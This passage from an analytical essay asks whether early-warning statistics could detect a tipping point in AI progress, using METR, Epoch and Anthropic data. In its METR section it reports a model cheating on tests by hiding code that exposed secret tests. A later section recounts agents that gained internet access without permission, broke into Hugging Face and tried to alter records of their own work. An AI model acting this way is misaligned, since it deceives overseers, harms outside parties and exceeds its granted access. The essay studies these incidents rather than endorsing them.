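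Sales of used electric cars have kept growing. Broker News (2026) reports a dealer's figures of 32 per cent growth in the first quarter of 2026, after 45 per cent in the previous 12 months. Dealers at the same meeting still said the market was at a tipping point, three years after the study's data end. A tipping point would produce fast growth, but so could falling prices and expensive petrol. A better test would be whether sales held up after petrol became cheap again.

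### Whether firms' use of AI could tip

The closest equivalent for AI is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The share answering yes to its original question, about using AI to produce goods or services, rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to 5.4 per cent in February 2024 and 9.7 per cent in August 2025. The share grew by about 0.34 percentage points a month in the first period and 0.24 in the second, so there was no sign of an accelerating cascade over those two years.

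In November 2025, the bureau changed the question to ask about AI in any business function. A firm that used AI only for marketing or bookkeeping could now answer yes, so the measured share could rise without any firm changing what it did. Suppose the new wording added 7 percentage points and ordinary fluctuations had a variance of 0.25. If an analyst joined the old and new series, a window with the change at its midpoint would have a variance of about 12.5, or 50 times as high, and an autocorrelation close to 1. The change in wording alone would produce this apparent warning signal.

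Keeping the series apart leaves little data to analyse. The old question produced at most about 57 readings, and the new one had produced fewer than 25 by early October 2026. In the earlier worked example, detecting even a large rise in autocorrelation took two windows of about 45 observations each. The survey's design also lowers the measured autocorrelation, because the bureau divides its sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six groups and questions a different group each time. Consecutive readings therefore come from different firms and have independent sampling errors.

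The survey also counts a firm where one person occasionally uses a chatbot the same as a firm that has rebuilt its operations around AI. Granovetter's model is more plausible for the decision to rebuild operations, because trying a chatbot requires hardly any coordination with other firms. To test for thresholds, researchers would have to follow the same firms over time, ask which of their partners use AI, and record when firms abandon it. If a supplier's adoption of AI made its customers more likely to adopt it, and this effect grew over time, that would be evidence of a cascade building up.

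### Surges in research topics

Researchers also take up ideas partly because others have. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted topics in 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Some topics surged, including diffusion models (a method for generating images), which went from almost no papers before 2021 to about 2,100 in 2025. Reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, grew steadily over the whole period, from about 138 papers a year to 1,202.

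They then looked for a pattern that precedes a surge. A topic had to meet four conditions:

- It had first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- It had grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the past two years.
- It had appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers a year.

Khanbayov and Kurban applied these rules to 223 topics as of 2022 and checked which had at least tripled at their peak in 2023 to 2025. The rules flagged 71 topics, of which 19 (27 per cent) tripled. That is about twice the rate for all 223 topics, of which 30 (13.5 per cent) tripled. The rules therefore caught 63 per cent of the topics that tripled. Among the topics they did not flag, about 7 per cent tripled.

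This is one of the few tests in AI that counts false alarms on later data. It was easier to pass than it looks, because the conferences published 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic's paper count could triple while its share of all papers grew by only a third. The test was also not fully blind. The paper set its numerical thresholds using data up to 2021, but the examples that motivated its four conditions include 3D Gaussian splatting, a way of representing scenes that emerged at the conferences only in 2024.

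Khanbayov and Kurban call their method a screening heuristic and say that its past success rate does not establish how well it will predict the future. It picks out topics that have already begun to grow quickly, so it measures momentum rather than critical slowing down. In the 2025 data it flags 126 topics, including reasoning, AI agents and world models, which predict how an environment will change. If the earlier success rate held, about 34 of them would surge. Even a correct forecast would only describe what researchers write about, which can change a great deal without a matching change in what AI systems can do.

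### Erosion before a collapse

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies the idea of a tipping point to society as a whole. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, AI contributes to many smaller harms, including manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, lost trust and economic disruption. Each may be survivable, but together they weaken the institutions that would normally repair the damage. Society then collapses irreversibly after a shock it could once have absorbed.

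In this scenario, accumulated harm shrinks the valley as phosphorus does in the lake example. The scenario fits the theory of critical slowing down more naturally than the other ways AI might cause a regime change, because it assumes that society has a state it returns to and that its ability to return declines gradually. If Kasirzadeh is right, recovery from comparable incidents should take longer and longer. For example, hospitals might need more time to restore services after each cyberattack, or public trust might take longer to recover after each deception.

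However, the hypothesis is conceptual and does not include a measured state variable or a threshold. Different institutions could also weaken at different rates, so a slow recovery in one would be weak evidence about the others. A study of recovery times would have the same problem as the electric-car study, because no two incidents are alike. Attackers may also become more capable, which would lengthen recovery even if hospitals were as resilient as before. One way around this would be to run the same emergency exercise every year, such as switching off a hospital's computer systems under controlled conditions, and record how long normal service takes to return.

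## What AI data exist and what a usable warning would need

Early-warning methods need many evenly spaced measurements of one system, all made with the same instrument. None of the main AI data series provides this, even though companies release new models almost every month and several groups score them.

| Series | Who measures it | Points so far | Typical spacing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
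| Time horizon, version 1.1 | METR | 14 models in January 2026, of which 11 set records | About three months between records | Large errors, and a ceiling at 16 hours |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | About 25 records since March 2023 | About two months between records | New results can shift old scores |
| Share of research that Claude leads | Anthropic | Six months, March to August 2026 | Monthly at best | The company rates its own work |

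### How far the time horizon moves between versions

METR runs a model six times on each of its software tasks and estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to the results. The log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists new models on 15 dates between March 2025 and May 2026, one day to ten weeks apart. The gaps depend partly on METR's capacity. A test takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models.

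In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1, a set of 228 tasks, up from 170. Of these, 31 take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The table shows how long the horizon takes to double, with METR's confidence intervals where it gives them.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
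|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A later starting date gives a faster trend with either set of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the measure, noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. But the new tasks also made the trend steeper. One version of GPT-4 scored 57 per cent lower on them than on the old tasks, and GPT-5 scored 55 per cent higher. Anyone watching for acceleration would have to allow for shifts of this size whenever METR changes its tasks.

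The errors are also large. METR puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the estimate for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, is 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. He quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy" and concludes that the acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. METR also warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable on these tasks.

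The measured time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, depended more on the scoring rules than on the tasks. METR (2026) detected cheating by the model more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one case, the model hid code in a trial submission that exposed the secret tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the horizon ranges from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats such attempts. The gap between these values, none of which METR trusts, is about 4.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at 89 days per doubling.

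Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update in November, with a title that begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and ends "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks help with the ceiling, but they also change the instrument again, so an analyst can't simply join the new readings to the old.

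Some critics doubt that the series measures the right thing. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people METR timed are a small and biased sample. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that in OpenAI's data on its own research work, the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the series implied. A regime change in benchmark scores could therefore have much less effect on actual research.

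### Two indices with more data behind them

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks, so one flawed test distorts it less. Epoch AI finds that record scores on the index have risen faster since 2024 than before. But because Epoch AI estimates the models' scores jointly, a new benchmark result can change scores from years ago.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes models it has not released. METR spent 11 weeks examining this and other internal data and reported its findings in November 2026. The main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

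That estimate had risen quickly. According to the newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's documentation for two recent models had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more and then at about 1.7. The last increase came from unreleased models. Based on public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

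METR's overall judgement is more cautious than the index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's best estimate that the pace has about doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and its rough guess that AI caused 80 per cent of the speed-up. METR also warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help competitors go faster too.

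Anthropic's index of the share of its research that Claude leads rose from 1 to 26 per cent in under half a year. Anthropic says it used its own models to make the ratings, so a new rater could change the result. Even with perfect ratings, the index would produce a false warning. If Anthropic rated a random sample of its work each month, the sampling variance would be proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share that Claude leads. That variance rises 19-fold as p goes from 1 to 26 per cent, without any loss of stability.

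### Why records hide recovery

The charts that people cite usually show only the best score so far. Poleg's *The Task Horizon*, for example, plots the running maximum of METR's estimates for 26 models, which can never fall. If the best model released each month scored 100, 104, 101, 103 and 107, the chart would show 100, 104, 104, 104 and 107, omitting the drop in the third month and the partial recovery in the fourth.

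Leaps forward are also misleading. Suppose the underlying trend gains 1.25 points a month and one exceptional model lands 5 points above it. The record then stays flat for four months while the trend catches up. The length of that wait depends on the size of the leap and the slope of the trend, not on how quickly progress returns to its usual rate.

An analyst could study the growth between records instead of the records, since the growth rate can fall. But this magnifies measurement error. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to a standard error of about half a doubling, so the difference between two such scores could be wrong by about three quarters of a doubling, roughly as much as the horizon grows from one record to the next. Part of the error cancels because all the models are tested on the same tasks, but nobody has published a figure for what remains.

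A score that is too high by chance makes growth look too fast in the interval before it and too slow in the interval after. If such errors dominated, the lag-1 autocorrelation of growth would be about −0.5. Better tests would reduce the errors and raise the autocorrelation, giving the same false warning as the improving instruments in the earlier example.

### Why a steeper slope is a different thing

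A steeper trend means average growth has risen, which can happen without any change in how quickly growth recovers from a disturbance. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, attributes the steeper slope to companies rapidly expanding the computing power they used for reinforcement learning. It predicts that growth will ease once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of total computing power. If so, growth will have sped up and slowed down again without any equilibrium weakening.

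A bend in the trend can also create a false signal if the analyst overlooks it. For example, suppose an index with 48 monthly readings gains 8 points a year for two years and 15 a year for the next two, with independent random errors of about 1 point. A single straight line fitted to the index runs below the readings at both ends and above them in the middle. Neighbouring readings therefore tend to fall on the same side of the line, and the autocorrelation of their deviations from it is about 0.75. Fitting a separate line to each half reduces the autocorrelation to close to zero.

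### How many readings it would take

Suppose someone had a clean series of growth rates, and its autocorrelation rose from 0.4 in an early window to 0.7 in a late one. The standard error of each estimate is √((1 − ρ²)/n), the formula used earlier for the Atlantic current. With 25 observations per window, the two standard errors are 0.18 and 0.14. The windows don't overlap, so the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.23. The rise of 0.3 is about 1.3 standard errors.

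| Observations per window | Standard error of the rise | Rise in standard errors | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.34 | 0.9 | 23% |
| 25 | 0.23 | 1.3 | 36% |
| 50 | 0.16 | 1.8 | 57% |
| 100 | 0.12 | 2.6 | 83% |

The last column assumes a test that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. The 25 or so records on Epoch AI's index yield about 24 growth rates, or 12 per window, so the test would miss such a rise about three times in four. With a new record every two months, collecting 100 growth rates per window would take more than 30 years. The formula also overstates how well the test works on short series, and it ignores measurement error.

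Measuring more often helps only if the system also recovers quickly. When observations are very frequent, the variance of an estimated return rate k is about 2k/T, where T is the total time the window covers, however many readings fit into it. Detecting a halving of k with the same 83 per cent chance then takes windows of about 80 return times each. This is a simple extension of the calculation above, and it assumes a steady k within each window.

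The earlier model gave a return time of about two years for the growth rate of AI capability, so each window would have to last 160 years, even with daily readings. For a process that recovers in two days, a window of 160 days is enough. Applying these methods to AI would therefore require finding a process inside a company or a single AI system that recovers within hours or days, and then checking whether its stability is evidence about the larger change.

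### Whether the agent incidents were flickering

In July 2026, OpenAI was running about 1,200 AI agents on cybersecurity tests, supposedly isolated from one another. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own work. This was one of several hacking incidents that year. One could see these incidents as flickering, in which AI systems briefly enter a state outside human control before they settle into it.

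The incidents don't establish that. Flickering happens within one system, whereas these incidents involved different models, tasks and safeguards. People also stepped in to contain the agents, so nobody learned whether the agents would have returned to their assigned work on their own. The number of incidents also depends on how many agents are running. If one run in 100,000 goes wrong, a company that increases its runs from one million to ten million will see 100 incidents instead of ten.

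To test for flickering, researchers would have to run the same version of a model many times in the same environment. The instructions would also have to stay the same, because METR believes their wording can influence how often a model cheats. During each run, the researchers would record at short intervals whether the agent was staying within its limits. Two peaks in the record, with repeated movement between them, would be evidence of two states. The researchers could then loosen the limits slightly, or substitute a newer model, and see whether the agent went outside its limits more often or for longer.

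Researchers need about 340 runs of each agent to distinguish one that breaks its limits in 5 per cent of runs from one that does so in 10 per cent, if they accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 20 per cent chance of missing the difference. METR's six runs per task are too few for that, and each run starts afresh. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The mixed results show that chance affects a run, but they don't show that the model switches between states.

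### Data that would help

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose more than a dozen metrics because benchmark scores may not reflect how much research AI does. They think companies could easily report their number of researchers, how they divide their computing power, and capital's share of research spending, but that tracking how researchers spend their time would take more work. Because some of the data are commercially sensitive, they also suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would be poorly suited to an early-warning test, though, because a change in one company might not show up in them.

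The table covers several of their metrics and some further measurements.

| Measurement | What it could identify | What confounds it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in research staff and computing power | Growth from outside the research loop, which sets the return rate in the earlier model | Better models bring in money that pays for both |
| Spending on people, on experiments and on running AI researchers | The returns to research, and whether experiments hold progress back | Wages and chip prices also change the split |
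| How researchers spend their time | Which steps still depend on people | The steps themselves change as AI takes over |
| Generation time | Whether rounds of improvement are getting shorter or have reached a minimum | Training runs overlap, and companies shelve some models |
| Daily or weekly scores on fixed research tasks | Fluctuations and recovery within one company | Models learn the tasks, or reach the top of the scale |
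| Recovery after a pause | How fast a company regains its usual pace | Pauses differ in scope, and safeguards change during them |
| Attempts by AI systems to evade control, per run | Whether excursions become longer or more frequent | Companies get better at detecting them, or the systems at hiding them |

Staff surveys are easy to run but hard to interpret. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR estimated that the company's overall pace was only about double its old level. It treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity is different from the company's overall productivity. Repeating a survey with the same questions might still show a change of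 direction, though not the size of the speed-up.

The report on Anthropic contains a rare clue to generation times. According to The Indian Express, three unreleased models finished training within a month or two of one another, the first in July, the second in August to September and the third in September to October. Training runs can last three months or more, as Chan, Winter and colleagues note, so these runs may have overlapped, and the later models can't have benefited much from the earlier ones. The gaps between them therefore don't show how long a full round of the loop takes. To measure that, a company would have to report when each model began to do research and when a successor built with its help began to do research too.

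A usable warning would need frequent measurements of a score that can fall as well as rise. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train the same small language model as fast as possible, comes closer to this than most benchmarks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. This is the longest of these series, but splitting it into two windows would still give only about an even chance of detecting the rise from 0.4 to 0.7. It also contains only records, so it cannot show performance getting worse.

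METR has turned the contest into a repeatable test. It gives an AI system up to $10,000 to improve an already fast version, then compares the gain with what people achieve for the same money. METR estimates, with some uncertainty, that each 1 per cent of extra speed costs people roughly $2,500. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. METR could run the same system every week to see how its results vary. But a single contest covers little of AI research, and the comparison with people depends on an assumed wage of $150 an hour.

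OpenAI's pauses in 2026 resemble the deliberate disturbances that researchers in other fields can seldom arrange. In August, the company said it had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks, and in September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models. A two-week pause is too short to have a detectable effect on the long-run growth rate. In the earlier growth model, with staff and chips growing at 0.5 a year, research effort rises by about 2 per cent during the pause. Progress then resumes about 2 per cent faster than before, a change too small to detect among fluctuations of 10 per cent.

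A pause could be more informative about a faster process, such as the number of experiments a company completes each day. If that number took three days to recover after one pause and ten days after a similar pause a few months later, the research operation would have become slower to recover. OpenAI's two pauses, however, covered different activities, and any new safeguards could slow the restart on their own. A company could learn more from short, planned interruptions of the same system, repeated every month without notice.

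### Milestones that experts choose

Another approach needs no time series. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose watching for particular advances that would unlock many others. They call these advances canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air. The method, also set out in *Canaries in Technology Mines*, is to ask experts and then map causes.

Researchers choose an event of concern and ask a varied group of experts what still prevents it. The experts then draw a map with an arrow from A to B wherever progress on A would allow progress on B. A canary is a milestone with many outgoing arrows, or one that lies on the only route to something important. In an example about election manipulation, campaign managers might say that voters stop talking to bots once they recognise them. Improvements in the bots' language skills would then be worth watching, and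 experts would map the advances that lead to them.

Cremer and Whittlestone also tried the method on AI that matches an average adult at economically relevant tasks. They drew the map themselves, using interviews with 25 experts, and identified three canaries from it: a system's ability to represent the separate parts of a problem so that it can recombine them, to store and reuse memories flexibly, and to reason about things it can't observe directly.

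One advantage of milestones for AI is that they rely on an account of what causes what, so they need neither an equilibrium nor hundreds of readings and could warn of a change that involves no critical slowing down. But the account may be wrong, and Cremer and Whittlestone say that their map is far from definitive. Reaching a milestone might also leave little time before the event, and a published map could even speed up progress by showing researchers what to work on. Cremer and Whittlestone would accept some false alarms to miss fewer real advances, but without a record of past milestones nobody can say how many false alarms to expect.

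The three canaries are also hard to recognise, because the chapter describes the abilities in words and sets no score for reaching them. Makrehchi's five tests for a break with ordinary technological progress likewise have no numerical thresholds. METR's November update suggests a more concrete milestone. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The first useful design would be easy to notice and would show progress on the kind of judgement that automated research still lacks. A panel should score the designs without knowing which came from AI, since staff might otherwise lower or raise their standards.

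### An alarm fixed in advance

Anthropic already has something close to an alarm. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the company has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development. In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold.

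METR's findings a few months later did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold of 2, which lies inside both the interval for the index and METR's wider range. The answer also depends on whether the threshold applies to all of the speed-up or only the part caused by AI. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone accounts for a pace of 1.8, which is below the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read her colleagues' report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. McCandlish has promised the company's own analysis. A warning is of limited use if people can still argue over whether the threshold has been crossed, and the company with the most to lose from stopping should not decide that question.

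A better rule would settle five things before anyone sees the data. The numbers below are illustrative, not a calibrated proposal.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Variable | Growth of an index like Epoch AI's, which an outside evaluator measures monthly on the AI system a company currently uses for research |
| Threshold | Growth of 25 points a year over six readings, against a baseline of 15 |
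| False-alarm rate | 1 per cent per check, with two checks a year |
| Lead time | Enough to complete the response before the next check |
| Response | An immediate halt to wider use of AI in research, and an outside review within a month |

If monthly scores scatter independently around the trend by about 1.5 points, six readings measure annual growth with a standard error of 4.3 points. When growth is steady at the baseline, the measured rate would exceed 25 points a year, causing a false alarm, about 1 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm over five years is roughly 10 per cent. The rule would detect a doubling of growth 88 per cent of the time, but a 50 per cent increase only 28 per cent of the time. If growth really doubled in 5 per cent of half-years, about four alarms in five would be correct.

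The evaluator has to score whatever system is in use, even if it does worse than its predecessor, and keep some tasks secret for the whole period. The evaluator also has to date internal and released models the same way. If public models are dated at release, three months after training ends, and internal models are dated at the end of training, switching to internal models adds almost 4 points in a year without any real acceleration.

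Speed is the main difficulty. An alarm that needs six months of readings would often sound six to twelve months after growth doubled. By then, the company would have made as much progress as it would have made in one to two years at the old pace. Even Li and colleagues' ideal observer might have little more than a week left. Halving the measurement error would reduce the number of readings needed from six to four.

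Safeguards that take a year to build therefore have to be in place before the alarm. The alarm can only trigger steps that a company can take at once, such as withdrawing permissions from AI systems or stopping a training run. Those steps have to do little enough harm that a false alarm is tolerable. An outside body should also have the authority to order them, and they should expire on a fixed date unless its review confirms that growth has changed.
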